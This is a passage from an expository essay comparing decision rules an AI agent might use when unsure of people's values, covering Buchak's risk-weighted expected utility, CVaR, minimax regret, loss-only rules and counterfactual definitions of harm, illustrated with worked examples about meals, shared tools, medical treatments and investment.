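The order of averaging may explain part of this. During training, Srewa and colleagues took the lowest reward on each question, so different countries could be the worst off on different questions. *APPA* (2026), which reports the same kinds of scores, averages each group's results over all questions before taking the lowest. If Srewa and colleagues also did this when testing, they trained the model on the expected lowest value but tested it on the lowest expected value. These two measures can lead to different choices, as the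 curry example showed.

The conflict between groups is less severe if the chatbot can treat users differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let it use information about which groups a user belongs to. They measure each group's distortion, which is the average utility the group would get from the best single policy for all its members, divided by what it actually gets. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion of the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. Distortion fell in every group they tested, including the majority.

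Their method works with overlapping groups, such as young people and people who like strong coffee. With enough data, it guarantees that each group's distortion is at most

(β/2)·(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher utility. The limit is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. It rises because answers that reliably follow people's preferences reveal less about how strong those preferences are. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less in general if the information about users says nothing about their tastes.

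Comparing each group with its own best result also prevents a group that nobody can help from determining how everyone else is treated. But a group can have low distortion and still be much worse off than the others, so this is not the same as Rawls's priority for the worst off. These methods are still experimental. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that developers had not yet applied methods based on social choice or plural values to widely available models.

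## Is there a defensible rule between the average and the worst case?

Under the worst-case rule, a one-in-a-million candidate for a person's values can determine what an agent does, whereas the expected-value rule counts a bad outcome only in proportion to its probability. A rule between them would give bad outcomes extra weight while still counting the others. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues for such a rule, starting from how we take risks for someone else.

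In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has a shoulder injury that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose either for yourself but should choose ice for him, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Her Risk Principle is to use the other person's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise to assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. "Within reason" rules out, for example, the attitude of someone who always stays home because driving might lead to an accident.

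Buchak treats uncertainty about tastes differently from uncertainty about attitudes to risk. If you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, neither flavour is the default, and learning that most people prefer chocolate could decide which you buy. But learning that most people would take a risk shouldn't decide whether you take it for him if a sizeable minority wouldn't. Her principle therefore fits best when an agent knows what someone values but not what will happen. A cook who doesn't know whether the next student likes coriander is closer to the ice-cream case, because the student knows her own taste and isn't taking a gamble on it. We can still apply Buchak's formula to a candidate set, but her argument supports it less there.

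### Risk-weighted expected utility

To apply the formula, we order the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, and write pₖ for the probability of getting at least uₖ. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + …

The risk function r(p) describes how much an improvement counts when its probability is p. It never falls as p rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, only the worst outcome counts. A risk-avoidant person's function lies between these two, as in Buchak's example, r(p) = p².

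Suppose your present job is worth 4 to you and you could join a start-up instead. That would be worth 1 if the company fails (20 per cent), 4 if it does moderately well (50 per cent), 6 if it does very well (29 per cent) and 7 if it is a spectacular success (1 per cent). You are sure of at least 1, with an 80 per cent chance of 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of another 2, and a 1 per cent chance of another 1. The expected utility is

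1 + 0.8·3 + 0.3·2 + 0.01·1 = 4.01,

so you should join. With r(p) = p², the score is

1 + 0.64·3 + 0.09·2 + 0.0001·1 = 3.1001,

so you should stay.

One argument for such functions is that many people make choices that seem to violate expected utility theory. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options, so expected utility theory can't explain both preferences, whatever utilities are assigned to the sums. REU can explain both, for example with r(p) = p² and utility equal to the square root of the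 sum in millions.

Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports a limit on caution that Buchak suggested in 2019. She thought that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half was not unreasonable, but was close to the most caution that reason allows. In the formula, this is r(½) = 1/6.

Even at that limit, the rule can stay close to the average. For the five people at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 who share a tool, the expected-value rule puts the tool at 2 and the worst-case rule puts it at 5. With r(p) = p², the tool stays at 2. If r is a power of p with r(½) = 1/6, the tool moves only to 2.5.

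Very unlikely candidates also keep a limited influence. In the leftovers example, the food had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making someone ill, and the agent threw it out under the expected-value rule if the harm was above 4,995 points. With r(p) = p², the threshold falls to about 2,500.

### Extra weight for the worse off

The start-up gamble can also represent a choice between policies for a society. Suppose one policy leaves 20 per cent of people at 1, 50 per cent at 4, 29 per cent at 6 and 1 per cent at 7, while another gives everyone 4. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being anyone, faces the same choice as the employee. Buchak argues that people in this position should use the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. If that attitude is p², they choose the policy that gives everyone 4.

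Rearranging the formula gives each group's weight. The poorest 20 per cent get 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, the next 50 per cent get 0.55, and the richest 30 per cent get 0.09. Buchak calls the resulting view relative prioritarianism. Everyone counts for something, but people count for more the worse off they are compared with others. With two people, p² gives the worse-off person three times the weight of the other. At her suggested limit, the ratio is five to one, so a gain for the better-off person can justify a loss for the other only if the gain is more than five times as large.

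She stops short of the worst-case rule because she thinks everyone who could have done better is owed a justification, though the worse off are owed a stronger one. Better-off people might accept losing 20 points so that others can gain 10, but they could hardly be expected to accept losing 2,000 for the same gain.

With weights based on rank, the designer doesn't need to know what level of well-being counts as zero, which is a practical advantage over Fleurbaey's compromise. That compromise switched from rice to curry when we added 100 to every value. With weights of ¾ and ¼, rice still scores higher after the addition, by 104 to 102.5. The designer still has to compare both levels of well-being and gains in well-being between people.

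Buchak also replies to Rawls's objection that utilitarians extend one person's reasoning to a whole society. She argues that people are allowed to take larger risks than the default in their own lives, because they bear the losses themselves, but nobody is allowed to make that choice for others. The weights for distributing benefits between people are therefore fixed, even though attitudes to personal risk can vary.

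The argument depends on people having an equal chance of being anyone, which Buchak assumes without defending. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that people behind the veil could then calculate their risks only if they knew how many people would be in each social class under each principle they consider. Under the worst-case rule, they need to know only how the worst-off group would fare. Weithman doubts that anyone could predict the class sizes, because they depend on things like which jobs people would accept at which wages.

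Buchak had replied to this kind of worry in 2023. Suppose we discovered that some arrangement always put 60 per cent of people in the upper class and 20 per cent in each of two others. Knowing this wouldn't tempt anyone to favour themselves, so she saw no reason to hide it from people behind the veil. Weithman answers that impartiality isn't enough. Class sizes vary with a society's technology, resources and public services, so a principle that depended on class sizes would suit only some societies, whereas the first principles of justice should hold for people simply as moral persons.

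This is an objection to Buchak's rule as a basic principle of justice, and Weithman allows that the rule may suit other distributive questions. A household robot doesn't need a principle for every possible society. It would have to know roughly how many people each option would leave badly off to apply Buchak's rule, which it wouldn't need to know under the worst-case rule.

### Whose caution should the agent use?

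The Risk Principle is also open to doubt. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, considers a patient who values every year of life equally and has two possible treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18. The second has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but with r(p) = p² it scores −3.42 and the first scores −2. If both choices are rational, a doctor who knows the probabilities and what the patient values still doesn't know which treatment to give.

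Thoma distinguishes three views of how a doctor should treat risk when choosing for a patient. The doctor may use any rational attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must use the patient's. Buchak requires the patient's attitude if the doctor knows it and a cautious one otherwise. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than those people would for themselves, even if their own choice would be rational and informed.

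Buchak argues for caution because people could reasonably complain that a choice made for them was too risky, but not that it was too safe, as long as the caution was within reason. Thoma objects that Buchak's 2017 paper doesn't explain this asymmetry. A patient who would gladly have taken the gamble also loses something when the doctor plays safe. Buchak later defended caution as fairness between a person's possible future selves, some of whom would be worse off than others. Thoma replies that this would support caution even when the doctor knows the patient is willing to take the risk. The later defence also seems circular as a basis for Buchak's argument about society, because it starts from a view about fair distribution.

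Caution is sometimes the wrong default. Thoma cites an argument by Hecht that an agent may take a risk for someone if it gives them a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. If every safe option leaves a person below that level, guaranteeing the least bad one may not be in their interest.

It is also unclear why an agent should copy someone's attitude to risk, even when it knows what that attitude is. If people value safety for its own sake, a risky treatment takes something from them even if it works, so the usual reasons to respect their values apply. But on Buchak's theory, an attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing what one values. Thoma compares this with a habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which a friend doing the shopping has no duty to follow. An attitude to risk may matter more than that, for instance as part of someone's character, but then the case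 for deference depends on that additional claim.

In the abstract of a talk for July 2026, Buchak (2026) describes a single framework for taking risks on behalf of others, whether or not we know their attitudes. Buchak again ties such choices closely to how benefits and burdens are distributed between people.

### Several people and an uncertain outcome

A harder problem arises when an agent acts for several people and doesn't know what will happen to them. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) shows that the agent can then apply Buchak's weights in three ways, all with unwelcome results. In his example, the agent acts for Cat and Dan, and two states of the world are equally likely. Each pair in the table gives Cat's welfare, then Dan's, and the scores use r(p) = p².

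| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Outcomes first | Prospects first | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | **32** | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 31.5 | 31.5 | **32** |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 29 | **32** | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

If the agent starts with outcomes, it scores the distribution in each state and then combines the two scores. It chooses C over D, although D gives both people better prospects, raising Cat's REU from 38 to 39 and Dan's from 26 to 29. If the agent starts with prospects, it works out each person's REU and then combines the two REUs. It chooses E over D, although D leads to a better distribution in both states.

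Nebel argues that Buchak's appeal to the veil leads to the third method. Someone who doesn't know who they are or which state they are in could be Cat or Dan in either state, so they would apply the risk function once, to all four equally likely possibilities. This favours D, which seems right, but the method goes wrong if D is unavailable. It then favours F over E, although E gives each person an REU of 32 instead of 31. It also favours F over C, although C has the better distribution in both states, again by 32 to 31.

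This is similar to the conflict between judging prospects and judging results that arose for other egalitarian rules. Nebel shows that Buchak's theory doesn't avoid it, even though the theory uses the same weights for individuals and society. A defender could accept that society should sometimes override what everyone prefers, as some egalitarians do. But Buchak wants to justify each policy to each person, and F is difficult to justify to Cat and Dan when both would rather have E.

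The difficulties grow when the agent's choice affects who will exist. Buchak has applied her principle to climate policy, arguing that because we don't know future people's attitudes to risk, we should be very cautious on their behalf. Mogensen objects that we can't calculate someone's REU if they don't exist in some possible outcomes, because they have no level of welfare in those outcomes.

One repair is to calculate each person's REU on the assumption that a particular population exists, add up the results for that population, and then apply the risk function to the possible populations. Mogensen shows this going wrong in a case with three equally likely states. One option has totals of 4, 10 and 10, so it scores 4 + (2/3)²·6, or about 6.67. A second option is the same except that one more person exists in the third state, with a life worth living. The second and third states now have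 the same population, so the method groups them and applies the risk function both within the group and between groups. The score falls to about 4.55, although nobody is worse off.

Another approach is to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome, then apply a shared risk function to the totals. Richard Pettigrew used this method to argue that, under some plausible assumptions, a very risk-avoidant total utilitarian should favour human extinction, because a long future might go terribly. He took this as a reason to doubt this kind of argument. Mogensen objects that the method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk. Suppose two people can have 5 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The method favours the toss, because its total is always 11 rather than 10. But if both have the risk function r(p) = p², the toss is worth only 2.75 to each, so both would refuse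 it.

These objections matter less when the agent acts for one person with several possible futures, or for a group whose membership and outcomes are certain. The agent then has only one kind of risk or inequality to weigh, so the order of the calculation cannot change the result.

### The worst tail

A simpler way to give bad outcomes extra weight is to average only the worst ones. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that does this. The designer picks a share α, such as 40 per cent, and the agent averages the lowest values until their probabilities add up to α:

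CVaR(s′) = (1/α)·Σ q(V)·V(s′).

Here q(V) equals P(V) for the lowest values, until these probabilities add up to α. The last value included may count only in part, and q is zero for the rest. With α = 1 this is the expected-value rule, and as α approaches zero it becomes the worst-case rule.

Suppose a cook can leave one of four meals for a student who might have a sensitive stomach, prefer mild food or love spice. The last column gives each meal's largest regret, which the next rule uses; lower numbers are better.

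| Meal | Sensitive stomach (0.2) | Prefers mild food (0.2) | Loves spice (0.6) | Expected value | Lowest value | CVaR, α = 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot curry | 0 | 2 | 10 | **6.4** | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mild curry | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5.6 | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| Soup | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.4 | 2 | **3.5** | 5 |
| Rice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 7 |

With α at 40 per cent, the score is the average for the first two kinds of student, so the cook leaves soup. The cook would leave rice if α were below 30 per cent and hot curry if it were above 60 per cent.

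CVaR is a special case of Buchak's formula, with r(p) = 0 up to p = 1 − α and a straight line from there to 1. At α = 60 per cent, the worse half of the outcomes counts five times as much as the better half, a ratio she thought close to the limit of acceptable caution. At 40 per cent, the better half doesn't count, so by her standard the cook who leaves soup is too cautious. Hot curry would still score 1 at that setting if spice lovers valued it at a thousand points instead of ten.

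Another reason to use CVaR, which doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, is that it equals the lowest expected value over all the probability distributions in which no candidate is more than 1/α times as likely as the agent thinks. This makes it a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a definite set of distributions. With α at 40 per cent, the cook allows for the chance of a sensitive stomach being 50 per cent instead of 20, while a one-in-a-million candidate can never count as more than 2.5 in a million. Splitting a candidate into two identical ones doesn't change the result.

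### The largest regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, compares each option with the best the agent could have done. For each candidate V, the regret of a state s′ is the highest value that V gives to any available state, minus V(s′). The agent then chooses the state with the smallest maximum regret:

R(s′) = max over V of [ max over t of V(t) − V(s′) ],

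where t ranges over the available states. The best meals for the three kinds of student are worth 3, 5 and 10. Rice therefore has a regret of 7 for a student who loves spice, while mild curry is never more than two points below the best, so the cook leaves mild curry.

If the best available value is the same for every candidate, subtracting it doesn't change the choice, so minimax regret gives the same answer as the worst-case rule. Each of the five people on a line would have a value of 0 with the tool beside them, so both rules place it at 5. The rules can differ when the best available value varies between candidates. The sixth person, whom the agent couldn't help, made the worst-case rule useless but has zero regret wherever the tool is, so minimax regret still places it at 5.

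The difference also matters when an agent knows what people want but not how to achieve it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives an example in which the records of three clinicians give survival ranges of 40 to 70, 20 to 60 and 50 to 100 per cent for the same treatment. If their patients respond in the same way, the true figure must be between 50 and 60 per cent. Suppose another treatment has a known survival rate of 52 per cent. Under the worst-case rule, a doctor uses the second treatment, because survival under the first could be as low as 50 per cent. Under minimax regret, the doctor uses the first, because it can fall short of the second by at most two percentage points, while the second could fall short of the first by eight.

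Manski and two colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2021. Several dozen groups run different climate models, and researchers don't agree on how to identify the best one. Cutting emissions aggressively costs more now, while moderate cuts risk greater damage later. A planner using the worst-case rule would focus on whichever model predicts the highest total cost. Under minimax regret, the planner also counts the money wasted on aggressive cuts if a milder model is right.

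Under minimax regret, an option that the agent would never choose can change its choice between the others, a weakness that the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in the 1950s. Suppose the cook could also leave a milk pudding, worth 7 to a student with a sensitive stomach and nothing to anyone else. The pudding has a maximum regret of 10, so the cook doesn't leave it. But its availability raises the value of the best meal for a sensitive stomach from 3 to 7, which raises the largest regret of mild curry to 6. The largest regret of soup stays at 5, so the cook switches from mild curry to soup.

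It is odd for minimax regret to make the choice between curry and soup depend on a pudding that the cook won't serve, though a defender could say the pudding shows how much more the cook could have done for that student. Somebody who wanted soup could get it by adding decoys to the agent's list of actions. Expected value, CVaR and REU avoid this problem because they score each option on its own. Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, so the cook would leave mild curry even if nearly every student loved spice.

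### What people choose behind a veil

Experimenters have tested versions of the veil of ignorance on real people. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer (*Choosing Justice*, 1992) asked groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income. The students didn't know which income class they would draw, and the result affected their pay. They could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, or maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum or limiting the gap between rich and poor. Nearly four in five groups chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, and almost none chose to maximise the lowest income. Grzegorz Lissowski and colleagues (1991) found that groups of Polish students favoured the same principle.

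Applied to a candidate set, this principle selects the state with the highest expected value among those in which every candidate's value is at least a minimum, L. In the example of the four meals, the cook leaves hot curry if L is 0, mild curry if it is 1, soup if it is 2 and rice if it is 3. If L is 4, no meal qualifies and the rule gives no answer. The groups had to settle on a minimum by discussion, which an agent acting alone can't do. The experiments also don't show that people would reject Buchak's rule, because none of the principles on offer gradually increased the weight given to the worse off.

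*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant. In a game about harvesting trees, some players had better fields than others, and the assistant could either help the worst-off players or maximise the group's total harvest. Participants who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst off more often than those who did, and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. Their attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the choice, and they mentioned fairness more often than the others did.

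With only two principles to choose from, the participants couldn't show whether they wanted absolute priority for the worst off or something milder, such as a guaranteed minimum. But the finding about risk is a problem for anyone who derives a fair distribution from people's own caution. Buchak can accept it, since she relies on a default attitude instead. She cites a study by Nord in which people counted the worst-off patients about five times as much as the best-off, although they were much less cautious about their own health. Her explanation is that people may take risks for themselves that they may not impose on others. If that is how people think, we would expect them to be more cautious when choosing for a stranger than for themselves. But a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma cites, found that people were more cautious for others in some situations and took greater risks for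 them in different ones.

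## When should only losses count?

Under all the rules between the average and the worst case, an agent has some reason to make people better off. Under the loss-only rule it has none. For each candidate V, the rule counts min(V(s), V(s₀)), which is never more than V(s₀), so

F(s) = Σ P(V)·min(V(s), V(s₀)) ≤ Σ P(V)·V(s₀) = F(s₀).

No state can score higher than the reference state s₀. A state s scores equally high if and only if V(s) is at least V(s₀) for every candidate with positive probability, because a shortfall for any one of them lowers the sum and gains for the others can't offset it. These are therefore the best-scoring states.

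The loss-only rule is a softened form of the instruction to make nobody worse off. The agent follows that instruction whenever it can do so without giving up any of its own reward. Probabilities and units matter only if some loss is unavoidable or preventing it takes effort. In those cases the strict instruction gives no guidance or requires unlimited effort, while under the loss-only rule the agent weighs the expected loss.

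If only losses count, a cook making soup for ten students has no reason to add coriander, even if all ten like it, and has a reason not to if adding it takes any effort.

In the coriander example, even a very unlikely objector can block a change that takes no effort to forgo. But if avoiding a loss takes effort, even a likely objector may make no difference. Suppose the nearest stock cubes contain coriander and the plain ones are a step further away. With both caring coefficients at 1 and a possible loss of one point, the cook uses the nearer cubes even if the chance of the loss is 90 per cent. So the cook may impose an expected loss of 0.9 points on someone to save itself a step, but may not take one point from one student in ten to give the other nine ten points each. Most people would think convenience the worse reason for causing a loss. Raising α₂ makes the cook's steps count for less,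 but the nine students' gains still don't count.

When only losses count, a gain under one candidate value function never makes up for a loss under another. Alamdari and colleagues concede that harm and repair can still cancel out within a single value function.

### Harming and failing to help

The main moral argument for the rule is that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) discusses a case from Philippa Foot. You are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only path that will get you there in time is blocked by someone you would have to run over. Most people think you must not drive on. One explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But driving on would also actively save five people, so MacAskill and Mogensen follow Shelly Kagan in adding a second principle, that reasons against harming people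 are stronger than reasons for benefiting them by the same amount (the Harm Benefit Asymmetry).

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that could save five dying patients by taking the organs of Billy, a healthy passer-by. Under the expected-value rule, the hospital takes his organs. The worst-case rule does not protect Billy, because someone dies either way. Under the loss-only rule, the hospital leaves him alone, because the five patients were already going to die and so lose nothing compared with the reference state.

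The asymmetry doesn't justify ignoring benefits altogether. If driving on would only bruise the person on the path, nearly everyone would think you should drive on and save the five, but the loss-only rule would give their lives no weight against the bruise. The argument from the separateness of persons doesn't justify ignoring benefits altogether either, as the example of soup for ten students showed.

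Because the rule adds up different people's losses, enough headaches outweigh one death. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when an identifiable group, even a single person, suffers much more harm on average than everyone else.

A third argument is that people can be expected to consent to a change that leaves them no worse off, while someone who loses by it has a reason to refuse. But a value function is a poor substitute for asking. A student might gladly lend a flatmate a saucepan, even if she is slightly worse off without it, yet object to a robot rearranging her room, even if she could find things faster afterwards. The loss-only rule counts the loan as a harm but not the rearrangement.

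All three arguments are weaker when the candidates are guesses about one person, as with the soup for one student. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her, with a utility of 1, but has a probability p of killing her, with a utility of 0. If any utility below 0.5 counts as a loss, medication has no expected harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5·p, so a doctor who minimises harm chooses medication however small p is. Beckers and colleagues see the appeal of not risking a bad result when a good enough one is certain. But if p is one in a thousand, surgery has an expected utility of 0.999, and many patients would want it.

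### Unjust starting points

If one student has locked the shared pans in his own cupboard, returning them makes him worse off. The loss-only rule counts his loss but not everyone else's gain. If the agent had arrived a day earlier, the same rule would have counted against locking the pans away. The rule protects whatever arrangement the agent finds, whether or not anyone had a right to it.

Sen made a similar complaint about the Pareto principle in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). If feeding the starving requires taking something from the rich, no Pareto improvement is available, but the society may still be disgusting. A defender of the loss-only rule can answer that the agent should measure losses from a different state, such as one in which everybody has what they are entitled to, but the designer would then need a theory of entitlement.

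### Compensation that nobody pays

In the 1930s, economists faced a similar difficulty. Lionel Robbins had persuaded many of them that there is no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Without such comparisons, they could still recommend Pareto improvements, but almost every policy makes somebody worse off. Abolishing a tax on imported grain, for example, makes bread cheaper but hurts landowners.

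Nicholas Kaldor proposed a way round this in 1939. A change passes his test if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. John Hicks used a related test the same year, which a change passes if the losers could not benefit from compensating the gainers for giving it up. Neither test requires anyone to actually be compensated. The coriander passes Kaldor's test if the nine students who like it could do the tenth enough favours to make up for the taste.

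Critics replied that the compensation matters only if somebody pays it. If the losers receive it, nobody is worse off and the ordinary Pareto principle is enough to justify the change. If they don't, the fact that they could have been compensated does not help them. When economists measure gains and losses in money, the tests also favour the rich, who can offer more for the same benefit.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. Suppose a cook can stock a fridge with fish or curry, and Ann and Bob can share either one in two ways. Each pair in the table gives Ann's value, then Bob's.

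| Food | How they would share it | How they could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| Curry | 2, 4 | 7, 3 |

Replacing fish with curry passes the test, because Ann and Bob could share the curry to get 7 and 3, which is better for both than 6 and 2. But once they have curry, worth 2 and 4, replacing it with fish passes too, because they could share the fish to get 3 and 5. Scitovsky therefore required that a change pass the test and its reversal fail. Neither change meets his condition here.

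The loss-only rule avoids these objections because it counts only compensation that people actually receive. An agent could add coriander to the soup and leave the tenth student a plain bowl. Nobody would be worse off, so this would score the same as plain soup for everyone, and the agent would have no reason to arrange it.

### Defining harm

Researchers have also tried to define harm so that machines can avoid causing it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive, but Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

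To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happens to a patient under an action a with what would have happened to the same patient under a default action, which here is no treatment:

harm h = E[ max(U(default) − U(a), 0) ],

benefit b = E[ max(U(a) − U(default), 0) ].

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, since half of the 20 per cent it kills would have recovered. In both cases, benefit minus harm is 0.3, the increase in the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the change in expected utility.

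An agent using their method maximises expected utility minus λ·h, where λ is its harm aversion. This is the same as maximising b − (1 + λ)·h, so the agent chooses Treatment 1 whenever λ is above zero.

The loss-only rule can't distinguish between the two treatments if a single value function represents the patient. Her expected value is 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 just after either treatment, so neither treatment counts as a loss. Richens and colleagues compare outcomes case by case, while Alamdari and colleagues compare values that already average over chance.

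Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is to give no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a doctor who only minimises harm would have to prefer this to Treatment 2. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone, but it is weaker against the method of Richens and colleagues, which also counts benefits. Their agent gives Treatment 2 rather than nothing whenever λ is below 3, because 0.4 is then more than (1 + λ)·0.1.

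Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility d in place of a default action. An act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than d and also worse than an outcome that another act would have caused. (They allow the comparison to hold some other facts fixed.) The amount of harm, in their paper on measuring it, is

min(d, u(o′)) − u(o),

where o is the actual outcome and o′ is the alternative that makes this difference largest. If the difference is negative, there is no harm.

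In their example, a restaurant bill is 100 dollars and the customary tip is 20. A customer with 30 dollars in cash does no harm by leaving 20, although the waiter would be happier with 30. A customer with only 5 dollars does no harm by leaving all of it, but leaving 1 dollar does 4 dollars' worth of harm. So an agent that minimises this kind of harm has a reason to help people, but only up to the default.

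The default also determines whether failing to give something is a harm. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs he might have given to Robin, he doesn't harm Robin, who had no reason to expect them. But if Robin is his caddie and gets new clubs every season, keeping them does harm him. Beckers and colleagues think that many disputes about harm are disputes about the default, and they see it as an advantage of their definition that it makes this visible.

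With a cure as the default, they calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients, because 20 per cent die and Treatment 2 would have saved 80 per cent of them. Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent it kills. If the treatments' effects are independent, then by the same reasoning treating nobody would harm 46 per cent of patients, because half would die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92 per cent of them.

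The two definitions also disagree when something else would have caused the same harm. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. If we ask only whether he would have been better off without the heart attack, it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues count it as a harm because it caused his death. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more complicated version of their definition that follows particular causal paths. They object that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes implies harm where there is none and is too hard to compute for large models.

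### How much more should a loss count?

A designer can move gradually between the loss-only rule and the expected-value rule by giving gains a weight w between 0 and 1:

F(s) = Σ P(V)·[ V(s₀) + w·max(V(s) − V(s₀), 0) − max(V(s₀) − V(s), 0) ].

Setting w = 0 gives the loss-only rule, and w = 1 gives the expected-value rule. In Richens and colleagues' notation, w = 1/(1 + λ).

The five people at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 show the effect. Their tool starts at 8, and carrying it takes no effort.

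| Weight on gains | Harm aversion λ | Best position |
|---|---|---|
| Below ¼ | Above 3 | 8 |
| Between ¼ and ½ | Between 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Above ½ | Below 1 | 2 |

Each step from 8 to 3 helps four people and hurts one, so it is worth taking if w, the weight on gains relative to losses, is above a quarter. The last step, from 3 to 2, helps three people but reduces the fourth person's gain, so it is worth taking only if w is above a half.

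Even a tiny positive weight on gains gives the agent a reason to help when helping hurts nobody and takes no effort. It also lets large gains outweigh small losses. For the ten students, the cook adds the coriander if w is above 1/90.

Giving harm extra weight is different from being averse to risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects a return of 100, with a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a certain 10 dollars to the return, or cancel the investment and give back her 80 dollars. If the assistant subtracts a penalty for variance, it never adds the 10 dollars, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. The penalty leads it to reduce market variance that it didn't cause. If the assistant instead subtracts λ times the harm it causes relative to leaving the investment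 alone, it never lowers Alice's expected return. It multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is below about 12 and adds the 10 dollars when λ is higher. Under the strict loss-only rule, it would have no reason to add the 10 dollars.

The threshold of 12 is surprisingly high. Even with λ at 11, when harm counts twelve times as much as benefit, the assistant still takes the largest gamble it can. A designer who wants a firm limit can set one directly. For example, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) keeps average harm below a bound that the user chooses.

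Sometimes harm can be reduced with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose was 17.3 milligrams. They report that a lower dose could reduce the harm by 90 per cent and the effect by only 2 per cent.

However, the amount of harm is often impossible to measure. A trial gives each patient only one treatment, so nobody sees how that patient would have fared with the other. Treatments 1 and 2 would produce the same trial results, with 80 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated ones surviving. Those results fit any share of harmed patients between 0 and 20 per cent. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) shows that this unknown share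 affects the calculation only if harm and benefit have different weights. In this example, a doctor can be sure that treatment is worthwhile only if λ is below 1.5.

Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from a comparison policy, a version of minimax regret. They tried this on decisions about right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The resulting policies varied substantially with the weight given to harm and the comparison policy used.

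The agent also needs to count the size of losses, not just their number. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this in *Counterfactual Harm* with three imaginary options for tuberculosis, scoring outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

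A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms will replace no treatment with strong antibiotics, and then strong antibiotics with weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the doctor will then go back to no treatment, and the average outcome will have been 3.5 at every step.

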